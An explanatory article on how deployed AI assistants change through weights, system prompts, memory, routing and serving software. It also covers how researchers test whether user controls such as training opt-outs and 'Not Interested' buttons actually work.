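# Transparency and user control over how deployed AI systems learn and change

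## How a deployed AI system changes

Transparency and user control concern what people can find out about the changes a company makes to an AI system already in use, and what they can do about those changes. The systems discussed here are mostly assistants that people talk to in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

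A deployed AI system's reply depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on the context, which is the text the model receives for that reply. The context usually opens with instructions from the provider (the company that runs the service). Along with the user's question, it may include stored information about the user, passages from documents and the conversation so far. Other software decides which model handles a request and how the computer carries out the arithmetic. A change in any of these parts can change the answer to the same question. Some changes come without warning. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address to which customers' programs send their requests.

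### Weights, and the training that sets them

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer starts with random weights and a very large collection of text, such as web pages, books and program code. For each token in a passage, the model computes a probability from the tokens before it. The training program measures the error as the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, xₜ. This sum is zero only if the model gave every actual token a probability of one. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar and many facts, but engineers cannot look up a particular fact in them as they would in a database.

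A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of data, such as sample conversations with good answers. This data can include users' own conversations. The error measure can be the same as in pretraining. Engineers may adjust all the weights, or they may keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. The second method, called Low-Rank Adaptation, uses fewer computing resources.

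Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a model using scores instead of example answers to imitate. The model produces several replies to a prompt, each reply receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people who compare replies, from a second model that predicts those people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as running tests on code.

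An AI assistant's weights usually stay fixed while it is deployed, so conversations don't change them. They change when the provider replaces one checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, with another. Everyone using that model gets the new one, though some users can delay the switch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, accounts set to "Latest" moved to GPT-6 when it was released, while accounts explicitly set to GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model. Free-plan users get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and don't have this choice.

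### The system prompt

The system prompt is the instructions that the provider places in the context before the user's words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this text opens every conversation in the Claude apps, supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour. Anthropic revises it periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the model.

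Editing a prompt takes far less effort than training a model, so companies can change prompts between model versions as well as with them. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a dated history of the prompts that Anthropic publishes. His *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 received a new prompt in January 2026, three months after its first, under the same version number. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 added a long section against reproducing song lyrics and an instruction to keep answers brief. According to an automated summary in Willison's collection, it also dropped rules that had told Fable 5 not to invite users to keep talking. Companies do not always intend these changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees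 or faulty updates put modified prompts into service in xAI's chatbot Grok.

Even Anthropic publishes only part of its prompts. For each current model, it releases one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published text does not mention, the model's reply described further blocks of instructions on memory, search and files. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

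A deployed model can draw on information in its context as well as in its weights, as one passage from a Claude prompt shows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The training data ended before these events, so Anthropic described them in the system prompt, adding that "Claude knows about them only from this notice", as Willison's page *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* records. The model can confirm the suspension when the notice is in its context, but its weights don't contain that information.

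### Memory and retrieved documents

Memory is information about a user that the assistant stores outside the model's weights and adds to later contexts. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context. Both memory and retrieved passages differ between users and can change with every conversation, so the model may receive quite different text from two people who type the same words at the same time.

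ChatGPT can draw on a growing amount of material from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) lists connections to Google Drive, Box, Dropbox and SharePoint, all between August 13 and September 10. The files stay linked to their source, so a colleague's edit to a shared document can change the answer someone else receives. To limit what ChatGPT draws on, users can open a temporary chat, which by default uses no memories and creates none, or keep a project's memory separate from their other chats.

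### Routing between models

One product name often covers several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* described a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models. The router was therefore an exception to the pattern of fixed weights, though the language models it chose from stayed the same between versions.

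In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that routed individual messages in sensitive and emotional conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A user who did not ask could miss the switch. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, when the fast setting handed a request to the reasoning model, the visible reasoning trace might not appear if the reasoning was brief. Usage limits also cause switches. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance continues on GPT-5.6.

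Anthropic makes its safety routing easier to see. Automated classifiers check each request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and a flagged request may go to an older, less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the user then sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and can turn automatic switching off in settings. The classifiers also examine memories, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. It is unclear how often switches happen in ordinary use. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that a related model, Fable 5, fell back to another model on roughly 8% of the tasks in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, but benchmark tasks are harder and more technical than most chats.

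### Serving software and numerical precision

Answers can differ even when the weights, the context and the choice of model are the same. Much of the variation is deliberate, since the software normally picks the next token at random according to the computed probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even at zero, replies still vary in practice, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding.

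Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they often have to round the result of an addition. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In the number format that most software uses, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the rounding in one person's reply. Usually this has no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different text.

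In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran small models at temperature zero on identical hardware, changing only which of two 16-bit number formats they used. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and the test. A differently worded answer isn't necessarily worse, but scores can change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that varying the type and number of processors and the batch size gave a standard deviation of up to 9% in a small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. The variation almost vanished in 32-bit arithmetic. The competition has only thirty problems, so a few changed answers have a large effect on accuracy, but the result still suggests that a handful of bad replies is weak evidence of a decline.

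Providers also change the serving software on purpose, for example by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. Other changes are mistakes. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks and affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak.

### Telling the parts apart

In the spring of 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and most users kept the new default despite notices about how to change it. On March 26 it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the context in sessions resumed after an hour's pause. On April 16 it added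 a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies, and in one later evaluation that line caused a 3% drop. Each change reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. This explanation comes from Anthropic, and users had no means of finding the causes themselves.

| Part | What sets it | How often it changes | Whom a change touches | Who can see it | Who can alter it |
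|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | With each new version, often every few months | Everyone on that model | The provider or developer; anyone, if the developer publishes them | The developer; users only indirectly, through training data |
| System prompt | The provider's staff | With new models and sometimes between them | Everyone on that product, or a test group | The provider; the public, where the provider publishes it | The provider; on the API, the customer who builds the product |
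| Memory and retrieved documents | The user's chats, files and settings | With any conversation or edit | One user, or a group that shares files | The provider; the user, in part | The user and the provider's software |
| Routing | The provider's rules, classifiers and usage limits | The choice can change with each message; the rules, at the provider's discretion | One conversation; everyone, if the rules change | The provider; the user, where a label appears | The provider; the user, by picking a model or turning switching off |
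| Serving software and precision | The provider's engineers and the load on the servers | Load varies constantly; software and hardware, at the provider's discretion | Any request | The provider | The provider |

### What becomes of a correction

Suppose a user asks when her town's museum was founded, the assistant says 1913, and she replies that it was 1931. The assistant will probably use 1931 from then on, because her correction is now part of the context, which the software supplies again for each new reply. This adaptation within a conversation leaves the weights unchanged, so without the correction the model would still tend to answer 1913. If a safety classifier moves the chat to another model, the correction can move with it, since it is part of the text. The correction is lost if the software trims it from a long conversation or if she opens a new chat.

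The assistant may also save the correction as a memory, which adds a line of text to the context of her later chats but not to anyone else's. ChatGPT does not save memories from a default temporary chat, but if she saves that chat, it becomes a regular one and follows her account's memory and training settings.

Months later, if those settings allow it, the exchange may be one of millions of examples in a training run. It can alter the weights only at this point, and its effect is hard to predict. The developer may filter the exchange out, or other texts that give 1913 may outweigh it. Training might also strengthen a broader tendency, such as giving way when users object. Any effect reaches everyone who uses the new version and remains in its weights even if she deletes the chat. If the new version answers 1931, she can't tell whether the date came from her or from the museum's website.

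### Three levels of access

An outsider's access to an AI system limits what they can establish about it. Black-box access, which ordinary users have, means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access, in its narrow sense, adds the probabilities behind the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular text). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms but counts limited access to activations as grey-box and includes the ability to fine-tune the model in white-box access.

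Changes to a model are much easier to detect with grey-box access, which shows the probabilities behind its outputs, than with black-box access, which shows only the outputs. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a certain first word from 0.60 to 0.55. Someone who sees only outputs would need roughly 800 replies from before the update and as many from after it to distinguish the change from chance. Someone who sees the probabilities needs about one reply from before and one from after. Chauvin and colleagues note that only a fraction of public services return these probabilities. Providers have a reason to withhold them, because an evaluator can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

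Professional evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added, which is little more than users get. Two of them, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data and internal test results, and finds that evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or model internals.

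All three levels describe access to the model, but a deployed system has other parts. An auditor with the weights behind Claude Code in March 2026 would have found no fault in them, because the problems came from a default setting and the handling of the context. For this reason, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, defines "grey-box" differently, as access to the logs, system prompts and retrieval stores but not the weights. Those records would have been more useful than the weights for investigating the complaints about Claude Code.

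## How to judge whether a control is real

A control over what an AI system learns is real if using it does what its label leads people to expect. Companies may offer a switch for opting out of training, a list of saved memories with a delete button beside each, or a menu entry for seeing less of some subject. Users often can't tell whether these controls work, because the effect may take weeks to appear and some working controls have no visible effect. For example, nothing on the screen changes when a company keeps a conversation out of its training data.

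Six questions help in judging any such control:

1. Can the user see what it governs?
2. Is what the user sees complete?
3. Does using it change the system's behaviour?
4. Does it reach data the company already holds, and whatever the company derived from that data?
5. Does the choice last when the company updates the system?
6. Can anyone outside the company check?

A control can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a delete button might remove a saved memory immediately but leave in place a summary the software wrote from it.

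### Where the questions come from

The demand that people can see what a control governs comes from research on user models, the records a program keeps about a person to adapt to them. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, worked on "scrutable" user models, which a person can inspect and question. In ERCIM's *Human Computer Interaction*, a page from a consortium of European research institutes, she described a way to store these records so that people can look up what the program has concluded about them, what information it used and how it interpreted that information. Suppose a teaching program concludes that a student understands fractions. With a scrutable model, she can see that the conclusion came from two quiz answers she had guessed, and correct it.

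If the program keeps each conclusion linked to its evidence, deleting the quiz answers also shows which conclusions to withdraw. Without the link, a conclusion can remain after the data behind it is gone.

*How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes a trial of Tutor3, a teaching program built to be scrutable. Participants could generally understand how the program had adapted the material and how to change that by editing their user model, though the trial also revealed serious difficulties. An assistant's saved memories resemble that editable user model, but a language model's weights do not, so Tutor3's approach carries over to memory much more easily than to training.

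*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by the media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, gives reasons to ask about completeness and updates. It describes ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithmic systems to account. A company can disclose so much that the important parts are hard to find, and a person can see a system's components without understanding how they behave together. Systems also change, so a disclosure that was accurate in March may be wrong by June.

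The question about behaviour draws on a philosophy paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), in which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, with weapons and self-driving cars in mind. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and bear responsibility for the outcome. Both conditions can also be applied to account settings. A switch fails the tracking condition if the company's software ignores it, and it fails the tracing condition as well if nobody at the company can say what it does, because an outside auditor then has no one to question.

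In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue for outside audits in which auditors get more access than ordinary users. They say auditors who see only outputs can miss failures that their test inputs don't trigger, and have little means of explaining the failures they do find. These limits are particularly clear for controls over data, because an auditor can tell from outputs that a feed has changed, but not that a company has deleted a conversation.

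### Whether satisfied users are evidence

Asking users whether a control works may not give a reliable answer. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues built an experimental social media feed and used it in an interview study and an online study. Participants were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random.

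One of those controls was a slider that claimed to adjust how popular the displayed posts were. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, report that a fake version had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their own experiment found a far smaller effect. They analysed responses from 762 US adults, each of whom browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had no setting, some had a working popularity slider, and some had a fake one that shuffled the posts and divided them into seven arbitrary groups. Average satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 of a point between any two groups of participants. A follow-up with 123 people using their own Twitter feeds also found little effect.

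The earlier study may have measured something other than a placebo effect. It showed only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider let people reach posts they would not otherwise have seen. In the 2025 experiment, people could keep scrolling. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* also casts doubt on the idea that having a choice easily fools people. Across its 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred.

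Satisfaction is a poor test of a control. In the 2025 experiment, average satisfaction was similar with the working slider and the fake one, so an observer could not have used the ratings to tell them apart. About 30% of the people offered either slider used it. Using the fake one raised the estimated chance of feeling in control only slightly, from 8% to 12%, but a false sense of control can do harm. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given finer control over their personal information chose to share more of it. If such a control doesn't work, they may be worse off than without it.

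### Testing YouTube's buttons

Recommendation feeds also learn from their users, and researchers have tested the feeds' controls by experiment. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published *Does this button work?*, a study with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos and randomly assigned volunteers to groups. In four of the groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals: "Don't recommend channel", "Remove from watch history", "Dislike" or "Not interested". In a control group, pressing the button sent no signal.

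Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* tested YouTube's user controls by pairing each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants compared about 40,000 of these pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, "Remove from watch history" 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

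These percentages come from pairs of videos that an early version of Mozilla's similarity model had selected for checking, so they can be used to compare the buttons but not to estimate how often unwanted videos appeared. Over the whole data set, the model's estimate of the rate of bad recommendations in the control group was about 2.3%. If a 43% reduction held there too, the rate would fall to about 1.3%. Most recommendations were unlike the rejected video even in the control group, but a low rate can still matter when the unwanted videos are war footage.

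"Don't recommend channel" is easier to test because its label is specific. About 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel when volunteers sent no signal, compared with about 0.1% when they used this control. That is a large reduction, but not the complete block the label suggests. Some volunteers may have found the channel again through search and watched it, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

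Users' impressions are at best a rough guide to whether a control works. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to* reports that 39.3% of participants saw no change after using YouTube's controls, 27.6% said the unwanted videos stopped, and 23% had mixed results. A person who sees no change could hardly tell from watching the feed whether the button does nothing or prevents a tenth of unwanted videos.

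The experiment also tested whether people would give more feedback if it were easier. Volunteers with the one-click button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's menus. A few very active people made that comparison unreliable. Without them, the rates were 50 and 23, a statistically significant difference.

### The six questions applied to one button

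*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more exact test of TikTok's "Not Interested" button. TikTok fills its main feed, the For You page, largely by inference from what people watch. No two accounts have the same history, so a difference between their feeds might have nothing to do with the button. The researchers therefore copied accounts by recording the viewing data that the app sent to TikTok from one account and sending the same data from new ones. In a trial of this method, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts without a history.

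The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. An automated account first searched for the subject and watched 25 videos about it. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the subject and skipping the rest. The researchers made four copies of this account. Over the next 200 videos, two copies skipped everything, while the other two watched each video on the subject and then marked it "Not Interested". For another 200 videos, one account from each pair went back to watching videos on the subject, while the other carried on as before.

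| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed after showing interest | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share of feed for an account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which the button reduced the subject more than skipping did | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs in which the subject returned after skipping stopped | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs in which the subject returned after use of the button stopped | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

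*Can the user see what it governs?* Users can see this only with some effort. They reach the button through the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video, and Kaplan and colleagues note that some users may not know it exists. Its name also doesn't make clear whether it applies to the video, its creator or the whole subject.

*Is what the user sees complete?* The researchers could not tell from this experiment. They could count the videos in each feed, but they could not see TikTok's estimate of an account's interests, which stayed on the company's servers.

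One test of a control is whether using it changes the system's behaviour. It can, sometimes by a great deal. In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that used a button to reject them. The accounts that used the button had watched every cooking video before rejecting it, yet their figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no interest in cooking. However, these automated accounts rejected every video they recognised as being about cooking, which few people would do. Some users report that the button does nothing for them. A statistically significant effect can still be smaller than people expect, and the researchers say that their results don't contradict those reports.

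*Does it affect past data and what the company inferred from it?* The fall in cooking videos shows that the button can counteract an interest inferred from earlier viewing, but not that TikTok discarded the inference. When accounts stopped using the button and watched the subject again, it returned in five of the fifteen runs. TikTok might have kept the old inference, or it might have inferred the interest again from the new viewing. Having a new account start watching the subject at the same time could help separate these explanations. If the subject filled the old account's feed faster, TikTok had probably kept some trace of the earlier interest.

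*Does the choice last through updates?* Nobody knows, because each test covered a few hundred videos at a single point in time, and TikTok can change the weight it gives the button at any time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time, so a good result needs repeating.

A control hasn't always failed when a subject the user dismissed comes back. Someone who takes up cooking again may be glad to see recipes, but someone trying to stop gambling would probably want her earlier decision to count for more than one evening's lapse. Both pressed the same button, which gave them no way to say how firmly they meant it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system responds to a person's behaviour but may be tracking the wrong reasons.

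*Can anyone outside the company check?* This team could, but it took considerable technical skill. They had to get around the protection that keeps the app's traffic private, work out undocumented data formats and make TikTok's own code sign their requests so that its servers would accept them. TikTok could block these methods in an update. An ordinary user has only one account, so they have nothing to compare it with.

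### What users want to know

People who use AI assistants have similar doubts. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 US users between August and October 2025, and 20 of them also sketched the information and settings they wanted. Most used an AI tool every day. The sample is too small to show how common any view is among Americans, but participants explained their distrust in detail.

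Information about security and privacy seldom determined which tool people chose. Fourteen participants named popularity as a main reason, and ten of those took it as a sign that a tool was safe. Fifteen had consulted companies' official documents, but thirteen of those only skimmed them. Eight doubted that the available information was credible, and a few also doubted the controls themselves. One participant had told ChatGPT not to remember a session and had no way to confirm that it had complied. Another had looked through the privacy settings of ChatGPT and Copilot and said, "I don't have a lot of faith in those toggle switches".

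Participants' wishes match several of the six questions. Nine wanted to know who could access their data. Five asked what companies store, train on or infer, and one of them wanted this to include usage patterns and guesses about income and political affiliation. A page that lists only what the user typed would be incomplete because it would omit these details. Eight of the 20 who made sketches wanted a short explanation whenever they changed a setting, with a chance to reconsider before the change took effect. Seven wanted finer permissions, some of them limited to a single session. With a single training switch for the whole account, a user can't allow training on conversations about recipes while excluding those about a lawsuit.

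Four participants in Cao and colleagues' study asked for independent evaluations or audits. One compared the idea to organic food labels and wanted certification from both government and accredited private bodies. These are stated preferences, and the researchers did not test whether such labels or settings would change what people do.

### Whether users should have to check at all

The legal scholar Daniel Solove has a more basic objection to individual controls. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that people cannot protect themselves by reading notices and making choices, as the law asks them to. Most don't read the notices, and many who do lack the background to judge them. Even a well-informed and careful person deals with too many companies to manage each one. Harm can also come from combining information that was innocuous when the person shared it,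 and nobody can foresee every combination. Ananny and Crawford similarly object that transparency can leave individuals to find, interpret and act on information themselves.

The objection is especially strong for training. A user who lets a company train on her conversations can't know what a future model will learn from them, and more settings would give her more decisions to make but not that knowledge. Solove does not conclude that the law should simply make the choices for people, since some have good reasons for wanting to share their data. Cao and colleagues suggest a compromise with secure default settings and finer controls for those who look for them.

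Users can also leave some of the checking to auditors and regulators, who have the time and authority to do it. A user must decide for herself whether she wants her conversations used for training, but one competent audit can establish whether the company's software obeys that choice for everyone with the same setting. Regulators can impose penalties. Facebook once offered users a setting that appeared to restrict their information to friends, but the company still passed their information to outside apps that those friends used. Hsu and colleagues recount that a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. The penalty came after the sharing had taken place, however, and it relied on someone discovering that the setting didn't do what its label said.

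Outsiders can discover such gaps only with enough access, and companies can reduce that access. Before Hsu and colleagues ran their follow-up, Twitter cut the amount of data researchers could retrieve, which limited how many participants the team could recruit. Mozilla asked YouTube for better research tools and asked lawmakers to protect public-interest researchers.

Developers have serious reasons for limiting access. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Internal details can also reveal trade secrets to competitors. Access can compromise other users' privacy too, because the logs and training data that an auditor might want to read contain their conversations. Casper and colleagues argue that developers can reduce these risks without refusing access, by letting auditors run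 tests through a restricted interface, having them work on company premises, and binding them by contract.

An auditor may be able to check a control over data without access to the model's weights. The auditor could open test accounts, fill them with invented conversations, opt out of training or delete the chats, and later have the company search its storage and training sets for the invented text. This would not require reading anyone else's conversations. The test accounts would need to look like ordinary ones, because a company that recognised them could treat them with special care. The auditor would also need to confirm that the search covered every copy. Cryptographic proofs about training could in principle reduce the need to trust the company, but for now an auditor would probably have to inspect the records and question the engineers who maintain them.

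## Keeping conversations out of training

ChatGPT's training switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and people who turn it off keep their chat history. Turning it off keeps most of a user's later conversations out of training, but OpenAI still stores those conversations, and a model that has already learned from the user's earlier ones does not change.

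### From the chat window to a new model

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the policies of six US developers for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and found no details of how any of them stores and processes chats before training. But the companies' help pages and published research describe the main stages reasonably well.

A provider must receive a message to answer it, and it normally stores the conversation so that the user can return to it. ChatGPT's training setting does not affect this storage. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat stays on the account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions. Even a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not use for training, can remain on its systems for up to 30 days for safety purposes. By contrast, the legal scholar Christakis (2026)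 reports in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that Anthropic may keep chats in its back-end systems for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days if she refuses. If she deletes a chat, the five-year period no longer applies to it.

The opt-out switch mainly takes effect when the provider selects conversations for training. The provider's software should skip chats from accounts that have opted out of training, and OpenAI also excludes conversations from its business products by default. From those that remain, a developer can pick the conversations most likely to teach the model something, such as those in which a user complained or asked for a correction.

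Before training, the provider may remove details that identify people. OpenAI (2025) describes Privacy Filter, which uses a language model to find and mask names, phone numbers and similar information in training data. By the company's own assessment, it outperforms competing tools. King and colleagues found that Microsoft lists names, phone numbers, addresses and account identifiers among the details it removes from Copilot chats. Masking these details doesn't make a conversation anonymous. If a user writes about her divorce and mentions that she is the only vet on a small island, anyone who knows the island can identify her.

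This stage also limits what deletion can do. OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule does not cover a chat that the company has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. A user who deletes a months-old chat can't tell whether the company had already done this.

All five providers in Christakis's study reserve the right to have people read some conversations, for example to judge the quality of replies. Opting out of training doesn't prevent all such reading, because most of the providers also keep the right to use conversations for security and safety. That can include investigating abuse and training the classifiers that detect it, so a conversation "not used for training" may still be used to train some of the company's models.

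The developer then has to convert the conversation into training data. It can train the model to imitate the conversation, or use the conversation to score the model's reply. The score can be a user's thumbs-up, or a program can compute it from what the user did next. Training changes the model's weights, and the developer then tests the new checkpoint and releases it to everyone, including people who refused to have their conversations used for training.

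Anthropic warns that turning off the setting that allows training on chats may not affect training already under way or models already trained. Someone who has shared an unpublished idea might worry that a later model will repeat it to a stranger. Christakis cites research in which production models reproduced long passages of famous novels, but notes that extracting a private chat would usually be harder, because an attacker can prompt a model with the opening of a novel but would rarely know the opening of someone else's conversation. He found few documented cases of mainstream chatbots revealing identifiable private chats in this way.

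### How the next message becomes a training signal

People seldom rate a model's replies, but they often react to them in words. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on those reactions without ratings or human labels. A model can often correct itself once a complaint is in its context, and the method uses training to move that correction into the model's weights.

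In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects that she had asked for YES or NO only. The training software now gives the model the original question again, with the objection added as a hint. The model doesn't write a new reply. Instead, the software goes through the old reply and computes how probable each token is with the hint and without it. For each token it takes the difference:

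Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation up to the reply, o is the user's next message, and yᵢ is the token at position i in the reply. Training makes that token more likely in that position if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model first gave "YES" a probability of 0.6, and gives it 0.9 once it has the objection. The difference in natural logarithms is about +0.4, so training makes "YES" more likely. Suppose also that the probability of the comma after it falls from 0.5 to 0.05. That difference is about −2.3, so training lowers the comma's probability much more strongly than it raises that of "YES". After enough such updates, the model should tend to stop after one word without anyone having to complain.

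The researchers call this method self-distillation because the model acts as its own teacher. On average, the update moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards those it computes with the hint. The researchers prove that, under idealised assumptions about how users respond, the update increases a hidden score representing what the user wants. Real users are less consistent than these assumptions require, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

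The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations, which supplied roughly 50,000 replies that were followed by another message. The conversations came from WildFeedback, which contains about 3% of the public WildChat collection, selected for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for a revision. A filter like this makes a conversation that went badly more likely to enter training than one that went well.

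Most results improved slightly. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares replies, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of difficult maths and coding prompts. With 14,000 conversations chosen at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval but lost 0.6 points on the difficult prompts.

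By contrast, training Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. Older models had written many of those replies, and users were dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations. The useful information was in the users' responses to the replies.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested how quickly a model adapts to one person, using other language models to play the users. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the retrained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one. Unrelated messages had little effect. For example, when the user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the differences were close to zero for every token of the email.

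The method has no separate check on whether the user is right. In the museum example, the correction from 1913 to 1931 would probably lower the probability of "1913", but a mistaken correction could do the same to a true date. The researchers warn that people could use follow-up messages to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that companies learning from such data need to be transparent and get consent. Their results show that someone who has left training on can give useful feedback just by complaining, without pressing a button, but they come from research models and don't show that any of the large assistants learns this way.

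### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already retrains its coding model, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes updates as often as every five hours. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people's work with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how users respond, and other programs convert those responses into rewards. The training program then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if it hasn't become significantly worse.

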